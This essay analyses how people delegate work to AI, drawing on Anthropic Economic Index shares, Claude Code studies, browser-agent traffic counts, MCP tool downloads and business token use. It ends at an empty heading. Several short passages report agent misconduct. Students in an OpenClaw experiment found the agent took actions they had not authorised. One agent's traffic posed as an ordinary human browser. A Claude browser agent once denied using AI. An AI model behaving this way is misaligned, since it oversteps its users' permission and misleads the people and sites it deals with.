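Approval settings are a poor guide to how people divide work with AI, because a user can turn off approval prompts and still discuss every stage with the agent, or approve each command after handing over the whole job. Anthropic has tracked this division of work since February 2025 in its Economic Index, a series of reports based on samples of Claude usage. On Claude.ai, its chat service, people mainly delegated in 41% of conversations in early 2025, 49% in August 2025 and 44% in February 2026. The share was about three-quarters in the API traffic that Anthropic sampled in August and November 2025.

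### The five patterns

An AI model assigns each conversation to one of five patterns. In *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) groups two of them as automation, where the aim is to get a task done, and three as augmentation, where the user works with Claude or learns from it:

| Pattern | Group | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Hands over a task, with minimal back-and-forth | Asks Claude to translate a document |
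| Feedback loop | Automation | Hands over a task and gives feedback as needed | Has Claude edit an email, then asks for a more casual version |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | Develops the work together with Claude | Reworks a cover letter with Claude, paragraph by paragraph |
| Learning | Augmentation | Asks for information or an explanation | Asks why bond prices fall when interest rates rise |
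| Validation | Augmentation | Asks for feedback on their own work | Pastes in a spreadsheet formula and asks whether it is right |

Anthropic gives the first two examples in the June 2026 report, and the other three are invented. A few per cent of conversations fit none of the patterns.

Feedback loops are hard to distinguish from task iteration. A user who asks for a more casual email, then a shorter one, then a different opening could be giving feedback on a delegated task or developing the email together with Claude. The first is a feedback loop, which counts as automation, and the second is task iteration, which counts as augmentation. Feedback loops made up about 12% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026. If the classifier had labelled half of them as task iteration, the automation share would have been about six percentage points lower, which is more than it fell between August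 and November 2025.

### The series so far

Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported at the index's launch that people used AI more as a collaborator than as an autonomous helper. The index's first report, by Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), covered over 4 million Claude.ai conversations and classed 57% as augmentation and 43% as automation. A second report a month later found no change in this balance, according to pixelsham's summary, *Anthropic Economic Index*.

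The largest shift came in the third report, *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, in which Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) found that automation had overtaken augmentation on Claude.ai and published the first figures for the API. Augmentation led again in the November 2025 data. The February 2026 percentages come from Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's report.

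| Report | Data from | Claude.ai: augmentation | Claude.ai: automation | Claude.ai: directive | API: automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | December 2024 and January 2025 | 57% | 43% | 27% | not covered |
| March 2025 | February and March 2025 | no change | no change | – | not covered |
| September 2025 | August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% | 77% |
| January 2026 | November 13–20, 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% | about 75% |
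| March 2026 | February 5–12, 2026 | 53% | 44% | about a third | lower, no figure in the main text |
| June 2026 | Spring 2026 | no overall split in the main text | no overall split in the main text | – | – |

Anthropic later restated the first split as 56% and 41%, with about 3% of conversations matching no pattern. The restated figures are better for comparison with later reports, because those reports also leave a few per cent of conversations unassigned.

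The estimated directive share for February 2026 is about 32%, practically the same as in November. Business Data Solutions gives 38.1% for people who had signed up within the past six months and 29.4% for everyone else. The estimate assumes that the newer users produced about a third of the conversations, which would also fit the overall automation share of 44%.

Most of the change in automation over the whole period came from directive conversations. Feedback loops, the other category of automation, stayed between about 10% and 14%. Even after the fall in November, the directive share was five percentage points above its starting level. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the underlying trend is still towards automation, but four readings are weak evidence for a trend.

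Anthropic lists June 26, 2026 as the date of the last update to the Index's page. The latest published split for Claude.ai is therefore from February 2026, before Claude Code began running in auto mode by default and before much of that year's growth in agents.

### Why the balance on Claude.ai moved

Appel and colleagues offered two explanations for the rise in automation up to August 2025. Better models may have needed fewer corrections, or users may have learned to trust Claude with whole tasks. Changes in coding work fit either explanation. Requests to create new code rose from 4.1% to 8.6% of conversations, while requests to fix errors fell from 16.1% to 13.3%, as would happen if people got usable programs on the first attempt.

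Part of the rise, though, came from Anthropic's switch of classifier from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4. When Appel and colleagues ran the August conversations through the older model, it labelled 45% of them as automation instead of 49%. By that count, the increase since the start of the year was only about half as large. If about 4% of conversations again fitted no pattern, augmentation would have been around 51%, still ahead of automation.

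Anthropic changed the classifier again for the November data, this time to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The automation share fell by four points, the same as the difference between two classifiers' results for the August data. Anthropic describes the effects of changing classifiers as modest, but an effect of that size could account for the whole reversal. Anthropic also reports that the shift back appeared across many types of occupation. This is evidence against a change in the mix of tasks but not against a classifier effect, since a model that classified "collaboration" slightly differently would do so across all occupations.

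With a million conversations, sampling error is about a tenth of a percentage point, so even the one-point rise in augmentation between November and February wasn't chance. The rise may not reflect a lasting change in habits, though, because each sample covered about a week and the weeks fell at different points in the school and working year.

Anthropic suggests that new features encouraged people to work more closely with Claude in November. These included file creation, memory that persists between conversations, and Skills for recurring work. This is plausible but untested, and some of these features could just as easily have had the opposite effect, since a user who can get a finished slide deck from one request has less reason to go back and forth with Claude.

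Programmers also moved work from chat to Claude Code and the API, but this shift was too small to explain the reversal. Computing tasks fell from about 37% of Claude.ai conversations in August 2025 to 34% in November. Even if the fall was due entirely to coders leaving, and every conversation they took with them had been automated, the automation share would have dropped by only a little over two points. The real effect must have been smaller, and may have gone the other way, because *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the coding that left Claude.ai as mostly augmentative.

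The other common explanation for the rise in collaboration is an influx of new users. The February sample overlapped with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which Anthropic says brought in many first-time users. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations, with more questions about sports results and the weather. These casual conversations may have made the average more collaborative.

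An influx of newcomers should instead have raised the automation share. Adding up the patterns that Business Data Solutions lists for each group, automation accounted for 49.8% of conversations among newer users and 41.5% among longer-standing ones. If newer users' share of traffic had grown from 25% to 35% and nobody's habits had changed, automation would have risen by 0.8 points. It fell by one point, so the shift towards collaboration, with the mix of users held constant, was probably slightly larger than the headline figure. However, the newest users may differ from others who joined within six months.

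### Experienced users and the pull of other products

The gap between newer and longer-standing users surprised Anthropic, which had guessed a year earlier that sophisticated users would automate more. Among longer-standing users, 29.4% of conversations were still directive, so The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* overstates the finding when it describes experienced users as collaborating with Claude instead of just giving it orders.

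More experienced Claude.ai users seem to delegate less, whereas experienced Claude Code users auto-approve more of their sessions. Both could be true if experienced people divide their work between the products. A programmer who used to paste a whole bug report into the chat window may now give it to Claude Code and use the chat window to think through a design. Such users would look more collaborative on Claude.ai while delegating more overall. Anthropic raises other possibilities, including that early adopters were different from the start and that people for whom Claude worked badly have left. Its comparison can't rule these out because it observes each user at only one point in time.

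Anthropic found that longer-standing users' conversations were also more often successful, as judged by Claude. The difference was about five percentage points, or three among people doing the same narrowly defined task. If iteration helps these conversations succeed, a high automation share on Claude.ai is not a sign of mature use, and there is no particular reason to expect that share to keep rising.

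### What the API figures measure

The format of API records makes them more likely than Claude.ai conversations to be labelled as automation. Anthropic can't link API requests to one another, so each record contains only one prompt and one response. Suppose an employee uses a company writing assistant built on Claude to improve a press release over five messages. On Claude.ai, the same exchange would be one conversation and would probably count as task iteration. Through the API, it is five separate records, and each can look like an instruction followed by a result.

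Some of the gap between 77% and 49% in August 2025 therefore comes from the unit of analysis. The rest probably reflects a real difference in use, since a customer's program can sort ten thousand invoices without any back-and-forth conversation. In the November data, 74% of API use was for work and 64% was directive, compared with 46% and 32% on Claude.ai.

The February change on the API is hard to interpret because Anthropic reports that augmentation rose slightly while automation fell sharply. Automation, augmentation and unmatched records must add up to 100%, so both statements can be true only if a much larger share of records matched none of the five patterns. For example, if automation had dropped from 75% to 60% and augmentation had risen from 22% to 25%, the unmatched share would have grown from 3% to 15%.

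Claude Code is the likely reason that measured automation fell. It had come to supply a large share of the sampled API traffic, and it splits a job into many small calls. A session with four prompts and ten actions per prompt produces roughly 40 records. Most come from the middle of the work, when the agent's software is returning the result of a command and no person has typed anything new. Such records contain little evidence of how a person is collaborating with the model, which is what the classifier looks for. If this is right, the fall came partly from the growth of agents, the opposite of what the figure seems to show.

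### How chat can become more collaborative while total use becomes more automated

A hypothetical group of users brings 1,200 tasks a month to an AI company, 1,000 in a chat product and 200 in a coding agent. In chat, they automate 60% of the 400 coding tasks and 40% of the 600 other tasks. In the agent, they automate 90%. They then move 200 of the coding tasks from chat to the agent and change nothing else.

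| | Jobs before | Automated before | Jobs after | Automated after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1,000 | 480 (48%) | 800 | 360 (45%) |
| Coding agent | 200 | 180 (90%) | 400 | 360 (90%) |
| Total | 1,200 | 660 (55%) | 1,200 | 720 (60%) |

Automation falls by three points in chat and stays level in the agent, but rises by five points overall because jobs move between the two products. This is another composition effect, though the earlier one came from new people joining a product. An analyst with only the chat figures would conclude that people were delegating less.

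The fall in the automated share of chat depends on the assumption that coding is more automated than other chat use. If people had automated only 30% of their coding in chat, moving half of that coding elsewhere would have raised the automated share of chat slightly, from 36% to 37.5%. The overall automated share would still have risen from 45% to 55%, because it depends on whether people delegate more of their coding after they move it out of chat.

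There is good evidence that users delegate more decisions to Claude in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. For the June 2026 report, Anthropic had Claude rate how much decision-making users left to it, on a scale from 1 to 5. The rating was higher in Claude Code for 26 of 31 types of output, and the average difference was 0.37 points. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same tasks, and the rest came from the different mix of outputs. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt.

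Claude Code users also choose Anthropic's most capable models more often, but that explains only part of the gap. Among conversations that used the mid-range Sonnet models, Claude Code sessions still scored 0.26 points higher. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. People who already want to hand over a blog post may choose Claude Code because it is built for that. If so, moving a reluctant user to Claude Code would have a smaller effect than the difference in average scores.

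The real Claude.ai and API shares can't be combined the way the example combines chat and agent. The November and February samples each contained a million Claude.ai conversations and a million API records, regardless of the true size of the two channels, and a record is a much smaller unit than a conversation. So we can't tell from the Index whether Claude use as a whole became more automated, though it most likely did, given the growth of Claude Code.

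### Cowork in the June 2026 report

The June report changed the consumer figures to combine chat and Cowork under the name "Claude conversations". Cowork is now widely used. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork's biggest use case is the mundane office work* describes an Anthropic analysis of 1.2 million sessions from three weeks in May 2026, across more than 600,000 organisations. About half of the use was for business operations and written documents, with tasks such as reports, checklists and presentations.

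Pooling chat and Cowork conversations makes later automation shares hard to compare with earlier ones. Suppose people automate 44% of chat conversations, as in February, and a hypothetical 80% of Cowork sessions. If Cowork supplies one conversation in ten, the pooled share is 47.6%. If it supplies one in six, the share reaches 50%, and automation appears to have caught up with augmentation even though nobody has changed how they chat.

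Under the new definition, the figures still count a weekly report when someone moves it from chat to Cowork, so this shift no longer distorts them. They continue to exclude Claude Code, so the larger shift to that product still distorts them.

Anthropic also replaced its week-long samples with continuous sampling. Personal use rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and tax questions were eight times as common on April 14 as on an average day in May. A single week can be unusual, as in February, when the sample coincided with the Super Bowl advertisements. Continuous data should make future trends more reliable, but the change makes new results harder to compare with earlier ones.

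A survey in the same report comes closer to what the worked example requires. Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 users to up to 20 of each person's sessions across Claude.ai, Cowork and Claude Code, giving each person a single automation share for all three products. People with higher shares expected AI to take on more of their tasks within a year and were more optimistic about their own pay and job prospects. This may just be because enthusiasts are more willing to delegate. The respondents also weren't representative. Only 12% were women, and their automation share was 7.3 points lower than that of men in similar occupations. None of the published shares can show whether the same people delegate more over time, but Anthropic could find out by repeating the exercise with these respondents.

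### Harmless automation and unsupervised collaboration

In the Index, automation describes the style of a conversation, not how much Claude does or how much freedom it has. Anthropic's example is a request to translate a paragraph into French. The request is highly automated because the user hands over the whole task, but it leaves Claude very little to decide. Claude only produces text, and nothing outside the conversation changes.

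A collaborative conversation can involve far more autonomous work than an automated one. Suppose an analyst spends ten minutes discussing a plan with an agent, leaves it to work on the company's sales data for three hours, then returns and asks for changes. The repeated exchanges make this task iteration, which the index counts as augmentation. If the analyst also requests three translations that day, each taking ten seconds, then 75% of the conversations are automated, but they take up only about 0.3% of the agent's working time.

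Wilmers and colleagues found six agent-hours for each employee-hour at Anthropic, counting only sessions that employees had started. Interactive use there must therefore include a great deal of work that nobody is watching, whatever pattern a classifier would assign to it.

The Index rates AI autonomy separately from automation, and higher autonomy does not always accompany more automation. In the November data, Claude.ai users gave Claude more autonomy on average than API users did, although API use was far more automated. Claude.ai tasks were also longer, at an estimated 3.1 hours of human work compared with 1.7 hours on the API. Between November and February, the average autonomy rating on Claude.ai rose slightly, from 3.38 to 3.41, while the automation share fell slightly.

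Users don't necessarily become less involved when Claude does more work. Anthropic compared work conversations by the typical pay of the occupation that normally does the task. In the best-paid third, Claude produced 1.34 times as much output per turn as in the lowest-paid third, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. Together, these differences almost exactly account for the doubling in tokens between the two groups. Many of the higher-token conversations would count as augmentation.

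### Who plans and who executes in Claude Code

Anthropic's study of expertise in Claude Code classifies the individual decisions in each session instead of giving the whole session a single label. It covers about 400,000 interactive sessions by around 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier lists the meaningful decisions in each session and divides them into planning, such as what to build and what counts as finished, and execution, such as which files to change and which commands to run. It then attributes each decision to the user or to Claude.

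Anthropic found that, on average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions. The typical session is therefore collaborative when judged by planning and automated when judged by execution, but the Index would have to put it in one group. The execution figure is more useful for assessing what could go wrong. A person might make the important choice about a project by deciding that a company needs a new customer database, but running the command that overwrites the old one is an execution decision.

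The percentages treat all decisions alike, so choosing a file name can count as much as deleting a table. They also depend on what the classifier labels as meaningful. Still, they are consistent with a simpler measure, the number of actions Claude took per prompt. Claude took about 8 actions when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

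Claude did more work per prompt for users with more expertise. Claude rated each user's knowledge of the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and who corrected whom. An accountant who has never programmed can be an expert by this standard if they specify exactly which rules a script must apply. A typical prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output in novice sessions, and 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions.

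Much of that difference seems to come from the kind of work that experts bring. When Anthropic held constant the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions and 13% more output per prompt. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions and 63% more output, compared with 140% more actions and over five times the output in the raw figures.

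Expert sessions also succeeded more often. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if a classifier judged that the user had achieved their aim and there was hard evidence for it, such as passing tests or saved code. Novices reached this standard in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher in 28% to 33%. In sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% of everyone else. Coding background mattered much less. Among sessions that produced code, the verified success rate was 34% for people in software jobs and 29% for others.

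The method itself creates part of the link between expertise and success, because the classifier infers expertise from the same transcript that contains the outcome. A user whom Claude repeatedly corrects will tend to get both a low expertise rating and a poor result. Testing users' knowledge before the session would avoid this. The finding that most of the gain comes between novice and intermediate is still plausible, since users have to know roughly what a correct result looks like to notice a wrong one.

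The tasks people delegated also changed over the seven months. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. Writing and data analysis together rose from about 10% to 20%. Anthropic roughly estimates that the average task in April would have cost 27% more on a freelance marketplace than the average task in October. The shift towards operating software matters regardless of price, because a mistake made while deploying a program can reach its users immediately, whereas a reviewer can catch a bug in a draft first.

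### Asking and doing

In its research on ChatGPT, OpenAI has classified messages differently, by what the user wants. A message counts as asking if the user wants information or advice, as doing if the user wants a piece of work, such as a draft or some code, and as expressing if the user wants neither, as with a greeting or a remark about their day.

OpenAI's "doing" category overlaps only in part with the Index's "automation" category. Directive requests and feedback loops are mostly doing, and learning is mostly asking, but the two schemes differ on task iteration. Someone who reworks a cover letter with an AI requests work in nearly every message, so OpenAI's scheme would count the messages as doing, while the Index counts the conversation as augmentation. A product's shares of doing and augmentation could therefore rise at the same time. OpenAI also classifies single messages, so a long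 conversation can contain both asking and doing, whereas the Index gives it one label.

The division suits chatbots better than agents, because a chatbot that is asked a question does little more than answer it. If an engineer asks an agent with server access why the payment system is slow, the message is a request for information, but the agent may run dozens of commands on a live system before it replies.

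## Agents that operate browsers, computers and outside services

Websites can record what browser agents do on their pages, so the evidence doesn't come only from the companies that sell the agents. Most of the recorded activity is research. *What AI Agents Did on Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026* (2026), a report from Microsoft's web analytics service, Clarity, found a purchase in about one of every 500 agent sessions on 979 shopping sites in late November. Even in those sessions, the user may have placed the order rather than the agent.

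### From the page to the click

An agent that operates a browser needs each web page in a form that its model can process. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), a study of browser agents' security, describes two such forms. In one, the agent's software converts the page into text and numbers the links, buttons and boxes, and the model replies with the number of the one to click. In the other, the model receives an image of the page and gives the coordinates at which to click or type. Some agents use both. The software carries out the action, and the model checks the updated page before choosing the next one. Codex runs the same loop with files and commands.

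Some companies build an agent into their own browser, as the AI search company Perplexity did with Comet. Other agents, such as the open-source Browser Use, control an ordinary browser from outside. A computer-use agent controls the whole desktop, so it can also edit a spreadsheet or change a setting. Agents can also call an outside service through a connector without using the screen, so a website has no clicks to record.

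### Approvals and handoffs

Products differ in where this loop pauses. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents' features, found that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asked for approval before sensitive operations, whereas Comet carried on by itself once started. The index gave Comet its highest autonomy rating and described it as representative of other browser agents. Both products may have changed since 2025.

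*Checkout appears in 25% of AI agent sessions vs 15% for humans* (Rijo, 2026) reports that many agents also return control to the user when they reach a login, a payment card or a confirmation step. This handoff differs from an approval, in which the agent completes the step itself after the user agrees. In the kettle example, the shop would receive the same order whether the agent placed it without asking, the agent placed it after the user approved the total, or the user took over the browser and paid.

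### Which companies' agents visit websites

HUMAN Security counts the requests that AI agents send to the websites it protects. It counted 2.6 times as many in October 2026 as in September, and roughly eight times as many as in August, according to *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026). Agents from Meta and OpenAI sent 89% of the October requests. Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in the United States on September 8, sent 59%.

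The August shares come from HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026). Combined with the eightfold growth, they give a rough volume for each agent, with all agent traffic in August set to 100:

| Agent | August share | October share | August volume | October volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse (Meta) | – | 59% | – | about 470 |
| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | 19.8% | 15.9% | 20 | about 130 |
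| Codex's browser tools (OpenAI) | 7.3% | 14.0% | 7 | about 110 |
| Comet (Perplexity) | 40.7% | 3.6% | 41 | about 30 |
| All agents | 100% | 100% | 100 | about 800 |

Comet went from the largest source of agent traffic to a very small one, though its volume fell by only about 30%. The launch of Muse accounts for roughly two-thirds of the total increase, but agent traffic would still have more than tripled in two months without it.

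Agent traffic can grow because more people use agents or because agents browse more thoroughly. An agent that compares 40 kettles sends many more requests than one that looks at three. On October 21, Meta reported that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse, and that about a quarter of them used it on any given day.

In October, 85% of agents' requests went to product and search pages and 1.9% to checkout. The checkout share fell slightly from 2.1% in August, but total traffic rose eightfold, so checkout requests rose about sevenfold.

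The categories describe the pages that agents open, and HUMAN Security notes that they don't reflect what the agent's operator intended. For example, an agent may open the checkout page just to find out the delivery charge.

The security company Cequence found a similar pattern when it counted visits instead of requests. In a sample of 281,627 agent visits across five industries in mid-October, 85% involved only reading pages or comparing products (Pogorelec, 2026, *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*). In about one in seven visits, the agent booked or bought something, signed in or managed an account.

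### Why checkouts are not purchases by agents

Data published by Microsoft Clarity in October seem to conflict with this. Clarity recorded a checkout in 25.21% of agent sessions, compared with 14.65% of sessions by people alone. The data came from 230,511 websites and apps between August 13 and September 9, and covered agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

The two figures differ partly because one is a share of sessions and the other is a share of page requests. If agents load 13 pages per session and a quarter of sessions reach checkout once, checkout makes up 1.9% of page requests, which is HUMAN's October figure, so both figures could be right.

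Clarity's 25% also seems to be based on a minority of the sessions. The study covered more than 5.2 million agent sessions, but Rijo calculated that its percentages imply a base of only about 1.2 million. A quarter of that is about 300,000 sessions, which would be about 6% of all agent sessions if the other four million included no checkout. The human percentage may also leave out a similar share of sessions, so this doesn't reverse the comparison.

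A recorded checkout may not be a purchase, because Clarity's automatic events include "begin checkout" as well as "purchase". Clarity also detects many events from button text and how visitors interact with a page, and it lists false positives among the limitations, so some recorded events may be wrong.

Agents may have a higher checkout rate because more of their sessions are on shopping sites. Suppose 30% of both agent and human sessions on shopping sites include a checkout, and no sessions elsewhere do. If 84% of agent sessions and 49% of human sessions are on shopping sites, the overall checkout rates are about 25% for agents and 15% for people. People may also use agents mainly for specific errands and do their idle browsing themselves.

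Above all, Clarity can't separate the agent's part of a session from the user's. If an agent finds a kettle and the user takes over to enter a card number, Clarity records one agent session with a checkout. It can also miss the agent's role, because a user who closes the agent and buys the kettle later on a phone would probably count as a human shopper.

For the November report, Clarity measured purchases directly on 979 of the shopping sites with the most agent traffic. It detected a purchase in 10,251 of about 5.1 million agent sessions between November 18 and 30, or 0.2%. Some of these purchases involved a handoff, so the agents completed fewer than 10,251 by themselves. The share of sessions with a purchase ranged from 0.09% for Google's agents to 0.90% for Microsoft's Copilot. About half of Muse sessions included some action, such as adding an item to the cart or starting checkout, but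 there were roughly 250 such sessions for every one with a purchase.

Over the Black Friday weekend, Meta paid Muse users $25 after their first $100 purchase, and the number of Muse sessions with a purchase nearly doubled. Black Friday discounts would have raised sales anyway, so it's hard to tell how much of the increase came from the bonus. Even on the busiest day, November 28, there were 497,870 agent sessions and about 546 million human ones, or fewer than one agent session per 1,000 human sessions.

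Clarity also reports that earlier in the autumn, weekly agent sessions nearly doubled in three weeks to almost 2 million (Naghdy, 2026, *Agents act, LLMs recommend, People browse*). This post and the October study both promoted Clarity's new dashboard for tracking agents, and neither gives the dates of the three weeks.

### How websites identify agents, and miss them

All of these counts depend on recognising agents. The simplest method is to read the name that a visitor's software declares, but few agents identify themselves in a way that a site can verify. The security company Arkose Labs found no verified identity in 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions between July and September 2026 (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*).

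Pogorelec describes an agent whose traffic appeared to come from a person using an ordinary desktop browser. The traffic first reached a telecom company's site in September, a day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent. Within three weeks it had grown from about 100 requests a day to at least 19,000. The agent signed in, completed an extra security check, reviewed bills and put phones in the cart.

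A browser update exposed the traffic because almost all of it switched to the new version within 48 hours, as happens when one operator updates a fleet of browsers. The company's customers took about two weeks to switch.

Counting agent visits by name can also overstate agent activity, because attackers can use an agent's name. During one week in October, a marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular consumer agent, all from attackers trying stolen passwords. That was about one and a half times the number of genuine agent visits Cequence counted across five industries that week, so a count by name would have been about two and a half times the true total.

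Security firms therefore look at behaviour as well. HUMAN Security combines behavioural signals with the names agents declare and, where it can, information from the sites' publishers. *FP-Agent* (2026) compared seven browsing agents with people to find patterns that distinguish them.

Some signs of browser agents are easy to spot. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of people who use AI to answer paid surveys, tested three browser agents in February 2026. When Perplexity's agent entered text, the form registered it as pasting. Asking an agent directly also worked fairly well. Anthropic's Claude agent identified itself correctly 33 times, called itself ChatGPT once and denied using AI once. But detection based on pasting would stop working if a company changed how its agent enters text, which it can do.

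Better detection can also look like growth. The security company DataDome attributed 33% of agent browser requests in September to Muse, but it had detected Muse for only the last nine days of the month. If DataDome detected Muse throughout October, its count of Muse requests would rise even if people used Muse no more than before. HUMAN's eightfold increase is probably too large for better detection alone to explain, particularly since millions of people set up Muse in those weeks.

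### Tools that read and tools that act

Website data leave out agents that use a connector instead of a browser. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined these connectors by collecting 177,436 public tools released between November 2024 and February 2026. The tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Developers bundle them into small programs called MCP servers. One server might let an agent look up and create calendar entries.

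An AI model sorted the tools into three types. Perception tools read or retrieve data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, for instance by editing a file, sending an email or transferring money. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. They made up only 36% of published tools, so they were downloaded disproportionately often. Fourteen experts each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's labels 81% of the time.

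General-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer drove the increase. This makes the result harder to interpret, because the same browser tool can place an order or scroll through a news site. If a developer installs one to read documentation, it still counts as a download of an action tool.

Downloads are also a weak proxy for use. A team that sets up a new virtual machine for every job may download the same server each time, while a server that is installed once and used all day counts as one download. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of 19,388 servers, and warns that they may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. The trend is decent evidence that developers increasingly want agents that can change things, but it doesn't establish that 65% of what agents do is action.

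Most action tools support medium-stakes work, such as editing files, though tools for financial transactions are growing quickly. Stein rated the stakes using a survey that asked workers how much their decisions affect others. The rating therefore reflects the occupation rather than the tool, so a harmless tool for bankers can score higher than a dangerous one for programmers.

Developers are the main users of these tools, and 92% of downloads were for computing work. Browser agents have a wider range of users. Stein cites a study by Yang and colleagues (2025), which found that people used the browser agent Comet mainly for productivity and learning between July and October 2025. Computing occupations accounted for about 30% of requests to Comet. The two percentages come from different classification methods, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

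### How OpenClaw users widen an agent's access

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. Users decide which files, accounts and services it can reach. For *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments that mentioned OpenClaw between January 31 and April 26, 2026. They used a language model to pick out first-person accounts and label what mattered to each writer, which left 73,093 posts for the main analysis.

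Users who posted about what the agent could do by itself kept giving it more access. One person with no coding knowledge wanted it to open programs and search the web. Another was arranging a phone number and a debit card for it.

This finding is based on about 40 excerpts from the 73,093 posts. A researcher read 20 randomly chosen excerpts in each of 12 categories, and only two of those categories concern the agent's autonomy. Ma and colleagues don't count how many users widened access or cut it back. The model classified the writer's main concern as satisfied in 44.4% of posts about what the agent could reach and who controlled that, compared with 77.3% of posts about autonomy.

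One OpenClaw user discovered that the agent was waking up 48 times a day to check whether anything was scheduled, and that each check cost money.

Public posts aren't a representative sample of users. Someone who has just given an agent a debit card is probably more likely to post about it than someone who uses one to sort email. One enthusiast can also write dozens of posts, and each counts separately. Ma and colleagues therefore describe their results as specific to this collection of posts, not as estimates for all users.

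*Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a small experiment, found more discomfort. It had 20 university students, most of them new to delegating work to agents, complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw. They were dissatisfied mainly because the agent did things they wouldn't have authorised, not because it made mistakes. Unlike most people who post about OpenClaw, the students hadn't sought it out, so they may be closer to the ordinary users that Muse and similar products now reach, though with only 20 students this is a guess.

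### The missing share of sessions without approval

Anthropic has published the share of Claude Code sessions in which users approved nothing manually. HUMAN, Clarity and Cequence publish no equivalent figure for browser and computer use, and couldn't calculate one from their data, because users approve or refuse actions inside the agent's own app. Anthropic also estimates that a person was involved in at most 73% of API tool calls, but that estimate combines every kind of tool, so it doesn't show how often people were involved in browser and computer use.

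The website data set an upper limit on how often agents act without approval. If Clarity detected every purchase, at most 0.2% of agent sessions on those 979 sites included a purchase that nobody approved, even if no agent ever asked for approval. For bookings, purchases, sign-ins and account changes together, Cequence's figures give an upper limit of about one visit in seven.

These ceilings apply only to agents that the firms recognised, and only to websites, so they don't cover an agent that deletes files on a desktop or sends messages through a connector. Only the agents' makers hold the records needed to estimate the actual share. Those records would show whether the product asked before each consequential step, what the user answered, and whether the user had taken over by then.

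## How autonomous business use is outside AI companies

Businesses outside the AI industry do most of their AI work on weekdays, and the weekend drop became steeper during 2026. This is the strongest evidence that companies are not running large numbers of agents around the clock, and it also suggests, less strongly, that people supervise the work.

### AI use at weekends

A shift to round-the-clock agents would raise the weekend share of token use. Kharazian, lead economist at the spend-management company Ramp, and Ryan Stevens, its director of applied science, looked for such a rise.

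Sunday's share of businesses' weekly token use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, moving further from the 14.3% (one-seventh) it would be if use were spread evenly across the week. Sunday's share of corporate card transactions was 6.5%.

The data come from businesses whose spending Ramp tracks. Kharazian and Stevens don't give the number of businesses or list the AI providers, so it is hard to tell how far the result applies to other companies.

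Part of the fall may be seasonal, since the last quarter includes Thanksgiving and Christmas, when many offices close on weekdays, which raises Sunday's share of use. But if holidays cut weekday use by 10%, a Sunday share of 6.3% would rise only to about 7%.

A change in the mix of firms using AI could explain more of the fall. Suppose startups do 12% of their weekly AI use on Sundays and other firms do 5%. If startups' share of all tokens dropped from 69% to 19% as other firms used more AI, Sunday's share of weekly use would fall from 9.8% to 6.3% without any firm changing its habits. That would be a very large drop in startups' share in under a year, so the changing mix probably isn't the full explanation.

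The Sunday figures also put a rough limit on round-the-clock agents. Suppose some agents use tokens evenly all week, and the rest of the use follows people's working hours. The share from round-the-clock agents then depends on how much of the other use falls on Sundays:

| Sunday share of other use | Round-the-clock share, late 2025 | Round-the-clock share, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69% | 44% |
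| 3% | 60% | 29% |
| 6% | 46% | 4% |

Even if all Sunday use came from such agents, they would account for less than half of the tokens in mid-2026. This maximum share also fell in every row, though the actual share could have risen if people's own Sunday use dropped sharply over the same months.

Total use can rise even when its share falls. If a group of businesses used 100 units a week in late 2025 and their weekly use then grew fivefold, Sunday use would rise from 9.8 units to 31.5, about 3.2 times as much, while its share fell from 9.8% to 6.3%. Use on the other six days would be about 5.2 times as high. With the same growth, the round-the-clock agents in the table's middle row would use about 2.4 times as many tokens, even though their share fell from 60% to 29%.

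Fivefold growth is only an illustration, because Kharazian and Stevens published shares but not totals. Sunday use rose if total use grew by more than 56%, which seems very likely. Token volumes in Ramp's data were still rising in late summer, when spending growth slowed to 1.5%, according to SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), an automated summary of a TechCrunch story.

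### Weekday work without a person

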